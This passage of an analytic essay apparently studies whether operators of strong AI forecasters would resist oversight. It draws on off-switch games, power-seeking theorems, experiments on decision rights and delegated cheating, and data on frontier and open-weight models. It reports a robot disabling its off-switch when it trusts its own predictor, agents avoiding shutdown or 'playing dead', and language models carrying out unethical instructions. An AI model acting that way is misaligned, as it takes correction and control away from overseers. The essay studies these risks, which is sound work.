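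One limitation they note is that the human is the game's only source of information about whether the plan is good. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. Suppose the robot has a predictor that tells good plans from bad ones 90 per cent of the time, and it forecasts that this plan is good. The probability that the plan is good rises from 0.7 to about 0.95. Waiting for the human is then worthwhile only if the human errs less than about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent without the forecast. A robot with good forecasts may therefore see an overseer as an obstacle, even if the overseer's advice was worth waiting for without them.

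### Operators in the robot's place

Putting human operators in the robot's place in the off-switch game can introduce a conflict of interest. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the original as a game of incomplete information, but the robot's objective is still the human's utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their original game to the one between a company and its employee, and note that the robot, unlike the employee, has no built-in conflict of interest. Operators, like the employee, may want something the overseer doesn't, and they may know exactly how much they want it.

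The following adaptation is an illustration with invented numbers, and does not come from either paper. The operators know that a plan will gain them 10. Their overseer permits plans of this kind with probability 0.7. If the operators defer, they expect 7. A refusal tells them nothing useful about their own interests, and simply costs them 10. If they bypass the overseer, they expect

10 − *qF*

where *q* is the chance that the overseer catches them and *F* is the penalty. They have a reason to defer only if *qF* is greater than 3. When the overseer catches three offenders in ten, the penalty must be above 10, and when it catches only one in ten, the penalty must be above 30.

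These figures assume that the operators keep the gain of 10 even if the overseer catches them. If the overseer also takes back the gain, the required penalty at *q* = 0.1 falls from 30 to 20. At *q* = 0.3, losing the gain alone makes bypassing no better than deferring, and any additional penalty makes bypassing worse.

Foresight may lower *q*, as it did for the directors who feared a fine of 40 million. It can also weaken deterrence when the operators' average estimate was already correct. Suppose half of all violations carry a 50 per cent chance of detection and the other half a 10 per cent chance. Operators who cannot tell them apart face an average chance of 30 per cent, so a penalty of 12 becomes an expected penalty of 3.6, which deters them. Operators who can tell them apart will still defer in the risky cases, but they will go ahead in the others, where the expected penalty is only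 1.2. The detection rate for each kind of violation and the penalty are unchanged, but the penalty no longer deters half the violations.

Operators have more to lose when they are ordered to give up the predictor for good, because they lose its help with every later decision. The ship forecast was worth 5 million, so twenty decisions like that would make the predictor worth 100 million. Suppose operators who resist are detected with probability *q*. If they escape detection they keep the whole 100 million, and otherwise they lose the predictor and pay a penalty *F*. In millions, resisting then yields an expected 100(1 − *q*) − *qF*, while complying yields nothing. To deter resistance, the penalty would have to exceed 233 million at *q* = 0.3 and 900 million at *q* = 0.1. Few companies that run ferries to an island could pay such a fine.

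Compensation would also work, at least on operators who care only about the 10. If the overseer paid them 10 whenever it refused a plan, they would have no reason to bypass it, and no penalty would be needed. But this would be expensive, and it might encourage operators to propose harmful plans to collect the payment.

### What the power-seeking theorems add

The goal is known in the ferry example, but the port machine would supposedly have the same reason to jam its stop button with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves between states, receives a reward in each, and chooses actions that affect where it goes next.

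Suppose an agent must eventually settle in one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and each state has a different reward. The rewards can be assigned to the states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. The theorems use "most" in roughly this sense. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards, shuffle it among the states in every possible way, and compare how many of the resulting goals favour each option. In Pac-Man, for example, most such goals favour staying alive, because a live player can still reach thousands of outcomes, while a dead one can reach only a single screen.

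Power here means the average reward an agent could achieve from a given state across many possible goals. Having more options usually gives an agent more power, but seeking power is not always the best policy. In one example, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of random goals. The shutdown theorem applies to agents that care about the indefinite future as much as the present, but directors who will retire in two years may care less about the options their company would have in twenty.

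The theorems fit the operators better than the disinterested predictor, which falls outside them because it has no reward to pursue. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extended the results from perfectly optimal agents to a wide range of decision-makers whose choices change when their goals do. These include anything that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes. The ferry board chose this way when it switched from lobbying to cutting fares because it wanted more passengers.

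A company that loses its predictor keeps its ships, staff and money. It can still do everything it could do before, although it may no longer know which actions lead where. The loss is therefore not much like death in Pac-Man, and the theorem about shutdown does not apply directly. An appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper is more relevant because it measures power by what an agent knows how to achieve. In its example, five final states are available. The agent acts at random at first, then learns how to reach three of the states, and eventually all five. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its power rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.83, although the same five states were available throughout. On this measure, a predictor can give its operators power by showing them how to use options they already have, and removing it takes that power away.

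The larger obstacle to applying the theorems is that human goals do not come from shuffling rewards at random. Many people strongly value keeping the law or leaving office on time, and an agent that puts the highest reward on accepting correction will accept it. The theorems show that such goals are a minority of the mathematically possible ones, but they cannot show that such goals are rare among directors or ministers, who grew up under laws and whom other people selected for their jobs.

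Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that real environments are seldom fully observable. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, adds that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. His argument is about AI systems, but people do not perfectly maximise a fixed reward either. Turner and colleagues also say they don't yet understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense takes power from others, which is what an overseer would most need to know about a company or a government.

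### Habit and conscience

The deterrence calculation assumes that operators will break an order whenever they gain by it, but most people don't behave that way. Suppose disobeying a lawful order would bother the operators as much as losing *L*, even if nobody found out. They would then comply when *qF* + *L* is greater than 3, so if *L* is 4 they need no penalty. Experimenters have measured how much people will give up to keep authority over a decision, but the model does not determine how large *L* is.

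Real habits may not involve calculation. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) offers a closer formal counterpart by considering policies that do not depend on any reward, such as a language model with fixed weights. The paper proves that if such a policy reliably shuts down in one setting, there is a limit to how fast the probability that it fails to shut down can rise as the setting changes. The proof assumes that the policy responds smoothly to small changes. A director who has obeyed every minor regulation for thirty years might respond quite differently to an order that would end the company, because that order is a large change from those regulations.

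Gunter and colleagues also found that safety can fail after an arbitrarily small change in cases they call "playing dead", where the agent enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An overseer of human operators has the same reason to check that compliance is real and lasting.

Correction requires more than obeying orders. Gunter and colleagues describe a stricter standard by Carey and Everitt, which requires an agent to shut down whenever asked, to ensure that it is asked whenever continuing would do net harm, and never to make shutdown harmful. Operators who would obey any court but hide what they are doing from it meet the first requirement and fail the second. A hospital that comes to depend on its predictor for emergency care may fail the third.

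Operators may also care about the people their plan would hurt. Suppose the overseer refuses a plan exactly when it would cost society 20, and the operators give weight *w* to that loss and weight 1 − *w* to their own gain of 10. They value the harmful plan at

10(1 − *w*) − 20*w* = 10 − 30*w*

This is negative once *w* exceeds 1/3, and the operators then accept the refusal without any threat of punishment, even if they care almost twice as much about themselves as about society. If they care less about society than that, a penalty is needed, but a smaller one than for selfish operators. For repeated interactions, Overman and Bayati (2025) prove in *The Oversight Game* that if the payoffs of an agent and its human overseer are suitably linked, the agent's choices to act alone cannot harm the overseer. Concern for the public could supply part of that link.

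### When operators think the overseer is wrong

Concern for society can also give operators a reason to bypass the overseer. Suppose the operators care only about the public, so that *w* is 1, but they believe that a plan the overseer has refused would benefit the public by 10. They now have as much reason to bypass the overseer as selfish operators had when they stood to gain the 10 themselves. Making them more public-spirited would not help, because they already think they are serving the public.

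Doubt would give these operators a reason to accept the refusal. If they think there is a chance *h* that the overseer is right and the plan would do 20 of harm, they should accept it when the expected harm, 20*h*, is greater than the expected benefit, 10(1 − *h*), which happens when *h* is above one third. They are then like the uncertain robot, and the overseer's decision is useful to them as evidence. A designer might be able to build such doubt into a robot, but nobody can set the confidence of a minister or a chief executive in that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that too much doubt makes the robot less useful.

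A predictor gives its operators a reason to be confident. Sometimes the reason is good, because the overseer may lack the predictor and know much less about what the plan will do. But operators can also overrate their forecasts, or mistake a forecast of what the plan will do for a judgement about whether the plan is worthwhile. Hirshleifer observed that when people's beliefs differ, "every person may be better informed, in his own opinion". In his example, a horse race costs 100 dollars to run and produces information worth only 5 dollars to society. The owners will still pay for it together, because each expects to win 90 dollars on his own horse.

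Giving the overseer the same forecasts could settle some of these disagreements. If the operators and the overseer disagree only about whether the plan will cause a loss of 20, seeing the same probability may change one side's mind. If they disagree about whether the loss is acceptable, like the divided ferry board, better forecasts won't remove the operators' incentive to resist.

### Rivals inside and outside

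Operators do not always share an interest in keeping the predictor. If it mostly strengthens the chair, two of the five ferry directors may be glad to lose it and may tell the overseer when the chair ignores an order. If their help raises the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.6, the penalty needed to deter the original plan falls from 30 to 5. The chair might learn from the predictor that his colleagues are likely to report him, but the prediction cannot align their interests with his.

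Rivals outside the company tend to make resistance stronger. Suppose two ferry companies compete for a licence worth 100 million. A company with a predictor beats one without it 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise each wins half the time. The expected values for the ferry directors are as follows:

| | Rival has a predictor | Rival has none |
|---|---|---|
| The directors keep theirs | 50 million | 80 million |
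| The directors lose theirs | 20 million | 50 million |

The directors lose 30 million by giving up their predictor alone, whatever the rival does. They might therefore fight an order that applies only to them, even if they would rather not have bought a predictor. An order that applies to both companies leaves each with the same 50 million as before. If a predictor costs 5 million to run, both companies would be better off if neither had one, so both have reason to support the order, provided each can check that the other has complied.

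## Experiments on foresight, authority and delegation

Experiments have tested some of the questions that the formal models leave open: how much a predictor improves people's judgement, whether people give up money to make a decision themselves, and whether they behave worse when a machine carries out their wishes. None of these experiments took a predictor away from people who wanted to keep it, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether people would resist losing one.

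### Forecasting with an assistant

Language models were poor forecasters when researchers first paired them with people. In a 2023 tournament, GPT-4 did significantly worse than the median of the human crowd. That November, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested whether a slightly newer model could still help people forecast (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). The 991 online participants in their final sample forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the dollar's price in roubles and the number of refugees and migrants who would cross the Mediterranean.

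Each participant got one of three chatbots at random. The first was GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to follow the habits of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The second was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group got an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

People with the good assistant made errors 24 per cent smaller than the control group's, compared with 28 per cent smaller for people with the deliberately bad one. The difference was not statistically significant, and it depended heavily on one question about the computing power of the bitcoin network. When Schoenegger and colleagues dropped that question in an exploratory analysis, the improvements were 41 per cent with the good assistant and 29 per cent with the bad one.

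Surprisingly, even the bad assistant helped. When the researchers asked it directly for the number of Mediterranean arrivals, its answer was 471 per cent too high, yet the people who consulted it did about as well on that question as the control group, so they evidently did not just copy it. Talking a question through may be useful even with a bad adviser, but the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment does not isolate the reason for the gain. The control group also had a chatbot, so the result compares better and worse assistants and does not show whether assisted people beat the machine working alone.

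### Whether the person still adds anything

Ming (2026) did make that comparison in a small pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, put them in teams of three, and had each person forecast live questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. Only some teams could use a language model. The score is the average squared error of the probabilities, multiplied by 100, so lower is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 25.

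| Forecaster | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Assisted people who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Assisted people who used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Assisted people who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four models working alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| The market's own prices | – | 3.5 |

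The 42 assisted people averaged about 13.6, slightly better than people without AI and much worse than the models alone. The nine who reasoned back and forth did better than each of the four models, the best of which scored 4.6, but their lead over the models as a group was only marginally significant. They did slightly worse than the market average, though Ming describes them as matching or exceeding it.

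Ming grouped the assisted participants afterwards by how they had worked, so the study cannot show that anyone who adopts the best group's method will get its results. The nine people in that group were also unusually curious and intellectually humble. General reasoning ability predicted accuracy among people working alone but not among people with a model. Ming calls these findings preliminary and is preparing a larger, preregistered replication.

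If the assisted participants would otherwise have scored like the unassisted ones, then without the model the copiers would have scored about 4 points lower and the best nine about 11 points lower. The nine who used the model to check their guesses would have scored 17 points higher. This last group resembles the directors who trust a 55 per cent accurate predictor too much, the case that Blackwell's theorem excludes. But people who feel that a predictor has confirmed their judgement may value it highly, and could resist losing it even though it makes their decisions worse.

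A larger comparison found no benefit from adding human judgement. In the working draft *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models and people to rank 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. They scored each ranking by its correlation with the amounts the projects finally raised, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a useless one. Three trained investors and a pooled ranking from 346 managers scored between 0.04 and 0.45. The best model scored 0.74, and combining its ranking with the best investor's lowered the score to 0.67.

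That combination was calculated afterwards. The investor and the model never discussed a project, so the result does not rule out the kind of gain that Ming's best nine achieved. The task also suited the models, because every project came with a short standard summary and the outcome was known within weeks. The ranking score also does not reflect how well the managers picked the top projects. The five they ranked highest raised 85 per cent as much as the five that raised the most, whereas no investor's choices exceeded 50 per cent.

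Combining forecasts works better when neither source is much worse than the other and they make different mistakes. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, a mixture of machine forecasts and market prices was more accurate than market prices alone.

People often fail to make full use of a better forecast even when they can see it. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw a personal AI's recommendation, and then revised their forecast. On average they moved 41 per cent of the way towards the recommendation, about as far as they moved towards a human expert's (44 per cent).

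Suppose a ferry director gives lobbying a 0.30 chance of saving the licence and a new ship 0.60. The predictor agrees about the ship but puts lobbying at 0.80. If the director moves his estimate 41 per cent of the way to the predictor's, he ends up at about 0.50 for lobbying and still prefers the ship. A four-step scaffold with the same predictor would lobby. The director and predictor together are therefore less effective at keeping the licence than the software, which gives a competitive company a reason to take the director out of the decision, as Gwern Branwen predicted.

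### Machines against the best human forecasters

Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of bots. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of its top forecasters with a team of the best bots in each of the four quarters from the third quarter of 2024 to the second of 2025. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's own synthesis, the human team won every time, although one of the four margins was small enough to be due to chance. As of May 2026, the top forecasters still led every individual bot, but on a simple extrapolation bots would overtake them around June 2027.

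The gap seems to have closed faster than that. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on September 5th an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth in the seasonal contest, which has hundreds of entrants.

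Neither result is conclusive. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using the 2024 forecasts as a baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and plans to collect new forecasts this autumn. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

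Top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis, so when machines working alone beat human forecasters in September, some of the skilled people who lost probably had AI help.

Good forecasts can already be worth a lot of money. The Hindustan Times article reports that one developer at an AI forecasting company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so it is weak evidence of the usual return. But the developer profited in much the same way as Hirshleifer's corn speculator.

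The ferry directors need to know what will happen *if* they lobby, which is harder to forecast than the usual tournament question of whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts its author consulted thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

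Research on policy experiments gives a more favourable picture. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave models descriptions of economics studies and compared the models' predictions with the effects the studies found. On 862 forecasts drawn from 21 recent papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. If a tutoring scheme raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations, an error of that size would put the forecast at roughly 0.05 or 0.15. The average error was nearly twice the median because some errors were much larger. The economists had also narrowed the problem to a few well-defined treatments beforehand, whereas the ferry directors must think of options themselves or ask the predictor to suggest some.

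### The price of staying in charge

An overseer can correct a compound without changing its predictor, for instance by taking a decision away from the operators or requiring someone else's consent. Experiments on authority are more directly relevant to this kind of correction.

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, studied a game in which one player could keep the right to decide or give it to another player. Players often kept it even when giving it away would have earned them more. Those in control put in more effort than was profitable, and a large share of their subordinates put in too little, even though this reduced their own earnings.

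In a lecture on the study, Fehr (2010) linked the reluctance to give up control to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. More loss-averse people were more likely to keep control. If the same is true of predictors, refusing a company permission to acquire one would meet less resistance than taking it away a year later, even if the predictor was worth the same on both dates.

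This experiment does not fully separate a liking for authority from a dislike of risk or distrust of the other player. A follow-up, *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), developed a method for separating them. The method finds the point where a person is indifferent between deciding and delegating, then measures how much she values each option as a plain gamble.

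Suppose a manager will let a colleague choose a project only if he does at least a certain amount of preparation. At that amount, she doesn't mind who decides. The experimenters can offer her two lotteries, one with the payoffs and probabilities she would face if she decided and the other with those if he did. Nobody makes a decision in either lottery, so her valuations reflect only the money and the risk. If she would accept 10 dollars in place of the first lottery and 12 in place of the second, she was giving up 2 dollars' worth of expected benefit to make the choice herself. Her attitude to risk cannot explain the gap, because it affects both valuations.

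These figures are invented, but Bartling and colleagues found such a gap in the large majority of their participants. They suggest the gap may explain why managers value power and why organisations struggle to move decisions from one person to another. An overseer may therefore not be able to get operators to give up a decision willingly just by compensating them for lost profit.

When experimenters gave decisions to teams, those that agreed easily valued keeping the decision much less than individuals did, and often placed no measurable value on it. Teams that quarrelled valued it very highly. A divided ferry board might therefore resist giving up a decision more than a united one would, even though some of its members may be willing to report the chair.

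*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan designed to separate three motives for wanting control: independence from others, power and self-reliance. Participants in both countries gave up something to keep control, but only self-reliance had a statistically significant effect.

This makes it harder to read the earlier experiments as evidence of a hunger for power. Operators who want to rely on their own judgement may resist an overseer who wants to decide for them, but the same preference could make them less attached to a predictor that would replace some of that judgement.

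Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested what people do with power by letting some participants decide how much money they and their followers would receive. These leaders could help the group or raise their own pay while reducing the total. In a first study of 478 people, leaders with more followers made more corrupt choices, as did those with more ways to enforce their will. A second study, of 240 people, followed leaders over time and measured their personalities and hormones. The testosterone finding in the title comes from this second study.

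A predictor can show a leader ways of using his position that he had not noticed, which may have a similar effect to giving him more options, though it does not give him followers. This is a conjecture, because Bendahan and colleagues openly gave leaders their options. Their leaders also had complete control over the payouts, so the study shows how people use unchecked power but does not test whether they would resist a check on it.

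### Getting a machine to cheat

Operators also need employees or software to carry out their plans. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tests whether people behave differently when a machine acts for them. Participants instructed human or machine agents to do tasks in which cheating paid.

The way people gave their instructions made a difference. Suppose a ferry company receives a subsidy for each passenger, and a manager wants software to inflate the count. If he has to write a rule, he must tell the software to report 700 passengers as 900. If he trains the software on examples, he can pick past reports that overstated the count. If he only sets a goal, he can ask for the largest possible subsidy and let the software work out how to get it.

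*Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that people asked for more cheating when they could train the machine by example or set it a goal instead of telling it what to do. This held whether they chose to delegate or had to, so the effect cannot come only from dishonest people choosing to use machines.

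The goal-setting version closely resembles a scaffold built on a predictor, whose user never has to say "rig the tender". Directors who consult a predictor at a meeting are less removed from the action, because they must read the word "lobby" and then order somebody to do it. They may still find it easier to approve a plan that a machine ranked first than to propose it themselves, but the experiment did not test that.

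Köbis and colleagues also let people instruct agents, including large language models, in ordinary language. Here people did not always request more cheating from machines than from humans, so a machine's presence is not enough by itself to make people less honest. The larger difference was that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions.

Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models in the study predate those of 2026, which may refuse more often. But operators who run their own software can remove a prohibition, just as they can remove a predictor's safety filter. A company that replaces its managers with software therefore loses some of the people who might have refused a bad order.

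### An experiment that takes the predictor away

On this evidence, ordinary people working with a strong predictor would often forecast worse than the predictor alone. They might accept some loss to keep making the decisions, and might ask for worse conduct if they could leave the details to a machine. These studies did not test whether they would defy an order to give up the predictor, but a laboratory experiment could.

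Teams of three could run a simulated company for twenty rounds and keep what they earn. The experimenters would write the rules of the simulated market, so they could easily supply a predictor better than any human. Suppose its forecasts are worth 2 pounds a round to a team. After ten rounds, an overseer orders some teams, chosen at random, to give the predictor up. A team can comply, appeal openly, or secretly keep a copy, which the overseer will discover with probability 0.3. A team that keeps its copy undiscovered gains another 20 pounds over the remaining rounds. One that gets caught loses the predictor and pays a penalty *F* out of money it received at the start. In pounds, keeping the copy is therefore worth

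20 × 0.7 − 0.3*F* = 14 − 0.3*F*

Cheating has an expected value of 5 pounds when the penalty is 30 pounds and −4 pounds when it is 60. Teams that comply at the lower penalty give up money to obey, which gives a figure for the *L* in the deterrence condition. Teams that cheat at the higher penalty may value the predictor for more than the money it earns, or underestimate the risk.

A comparison group would help tell these apart. Its teams would have no predictor but receive a cash subsidy of 2 pounds a round, and the overseer would order them to give it up on the same terms. If teams cheat more often to keep the predictor than to keep the cash, something about foresight makes people reluctant to lose it. Another group could keep its predictor but hand its decisions to the overseer, to test whether people mind handing over decisions more than giving up the predictor.

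The experimenters could also let some teams ask the predictor about the overseer before they respond to the order. Half the hiding places could carry a 50 per cent risk of discovery and half a 10 per cent risk, like the violations in the deterrence model. A penalty of 60 pounds should still deter teams that can't tell which kind they have, but a team that learns its hiding place carries the lower risk expects to gain 20 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 60 = 12 pounds by cheating. If the formal models are right about foresight and deterrence, about half of the teams with this information would cheat, and almost none of the others would.

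In another variation, the simulated company's plans would cost a real charity money, and the experimenters would tell some teams that this is why they must stop. If those teams cheated less, that would suggest that operators accept correction more readily when they can see the harm. The overseer could also give a reason that the team's own predictor contradicts, which would test whether confident operators defy an overseer they think is wrong.

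The choice of participants matters as much as the design. Schoenegger and colleagues paid online volunteers 5 dollars each, with a chance of a 100-dollar prize, and Ming paid 20 dollars a session. Company directors and serving officials should also take part, since they may be more used to obeying regulators or getting around them. But no laboratory can offer them a stake as large as a monopoly or an election. For decisions on that scale, the available evidence is how real organisations behaved when someone tried to take away their information advantage.

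## Who controls the strongest AI systems, and how researchers rate the danger

A regulator who wants to correct the operators of strong predictors needs to know roughly how many such operators there are. Nobody can count them yet, because today's frontier models are mostly agents, not goal-free predictors. Companies train these models to write and run code, use websites and carry out long tasks, so their conduct is poor evidence of how a goal-free predictor would behave. But the companies that build them would probably be among the first to build and hold a strong predictor, because it would need much the same chips, data and engineers.

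### Models that only insiders can use

Some of the strongest models of 2026 never went on general sale. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Anthropic offered Claude Mythos to roughly fifty partner organisations from early April. In June it released the next version to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, and to the public as Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was the same model behind a filter that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. OpenAI also limited the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group, and in October it published mathematics results from a model it had not released.

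Anthropic's partners are operators, but Anthropic can cut them off, as it did to every user of both models in June after a US government directive. Restricted access gives no one the same power over Anthropic, whose own staff can use models that no customer has seen.

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are also moving their own systems to safer standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. For some time before the announcement, the two companies and the government knew about a flaw that affects almost everyone else. Outsiders can't tell how long, because the companies are withholding the exact dates along with their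 methods.

OpenAI and Anthropic said the public faced no immediate threat. The US National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. By their own account, both companies behaved well. But a company that meant to exploit such a discovery would not have announced it, so publicly known cases will tend to be those in which the holder behaved well.

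Companies that keep a model private must also protect it from theft. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, relays a Financial Times finding that security at OpenAI and Anthropic is at or just below level three on a five-level scale devised by the research organisation RAND. That is enough to stop ordinary attackers but not foreign intelligence services. If the finding is right, a few governments may be able to obtain models that the companies think they alone control.

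### What it costs to lead and to follow

Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, though it labels the figure speculative. A thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need more than five years to do that many.

Catching up with a leading model takes less computing than building it first. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which the same thousand chips could do in less than six months. That was about one-eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5, yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5.

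Kimi K2.5 is an *open-weight* model, which means anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machines, though few people have machines large enough. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article, covers a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. Mozilla calls such a model open but says most people who hold it can't run it. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

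A small organisation can pay another company to run an open model, but that company can cut off its access. Wealthier operators can own the chips and ask more questions. A ferry company that can afford a hundred queries may compare a handful of plans for keeping its licence, and with a million it may also compare the ministry's likely responses to each plan.

### How far open models trail

Epoch found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months and 8 points on its index behind the leading model from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it compared the best open-weight model available with earlier leading models to find the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Epoch had found an average delay of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

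The "not significantly better" test is generous to open models. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from resampled data and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the older leader in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the older leader's, the delay rose to six months.

Others have used different tests. Mozilla compared models by the length of task they can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index designed for comparing models over several years. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested skill at cyberattacks. Barry measured the same skill with an Epoch index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

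| Source | Ability tested | Open model or period | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task | Data to 1 September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The variation comes partly from when people measure. The delay grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later.

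All these figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. Raschka and Epoch also compare open models only with models that companies have released or that have enough public scores. If Anthropic had used a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that matched it four months after release would be seven months behind what Anthropic's staff had.

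None of the tests measured forecasting, and the delay seems to depend on the skill. It was longer for cyberattacks, where the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". A model that trails can still be dangerous. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

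### Seven weeks at the top

Which model is strongest also changes often. In Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, led between then and June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

Epoch counted a change of leader whenever one model replaced another, even if the same company made both. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and kept it for 96 days, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so an overseer would have faced the same company for 194 days. Epoch also counted every change in score, however small, so some of the 17 models may have been only nominally better than the ones they replaced.

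The lead has passed between American companies. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and always by at least four. The US government could therefore apply its own laws to each company that takes the lead, while other governments would have to rely on the United States or go without that control.

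This is evidence against a lasting monopoly on the strongest public model, but it does not rule out a small group of companies taking turns in the lead. The ferry directors' rivals might be glad that three companies sell good forecasts, but a regulator who has to correct all three would care more about whether they share an interest in resisting.

### What a short lead could be worth

The threat from a lead of a few months depends mostly on whether the leader can use the gains from one forecast to profit more from the next.

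Suppose two investment firms each have 100 million, and a predictor lets one of them earn an extra 5 per cent a week. After 17 weeks, that firm has 229 million and its rival still has 100 million. The rival then gets an equally good predictor, and both grow at the same rate. The first firm stays 2.3 times as large for as long as this continues, even though it no longer has better predictions. A lead of seven weeks would leave it 1.4 times as large.

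Growth like this requires other people to keep losing money. The developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months would have about $108 billion after another seven months at the same rate, and the people betting against him could hardly pay that much. If the firm with the predictor instead earned a fixed 5 million a week, it would finish 85 million ahead of the other firm, a lead that would matter less as both firms grew.

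A short lead can also settle one large decision. In the earlier example, a ferry company expected 80 million from the tender if only it had a predictor and 50 million if its rival had one too. To expect the extra 30 million, the company must be the only one with a predictor on the day of the tender. If the licence runs for ten years, a seven-week lead that covers that day could decide who runs the ferries for the whole period, but the same lead a year later would come too late to affect the tender.

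Predictors might also help their owners build better predictors. Let *c*(*t*) be the leader's ability at time *t*, and suppose a follower goes through the same stages *L* months later. The gap between them is then

*c*(*t*) − *c*(*t* − *L*)

This gap widens when progress speeds up, even if *L* stays the same. On Epoch's stricter test, *L* is six months and the gap is 8 points. If progress were twice as fast, the same *L* would produce a gap of about 16 points.

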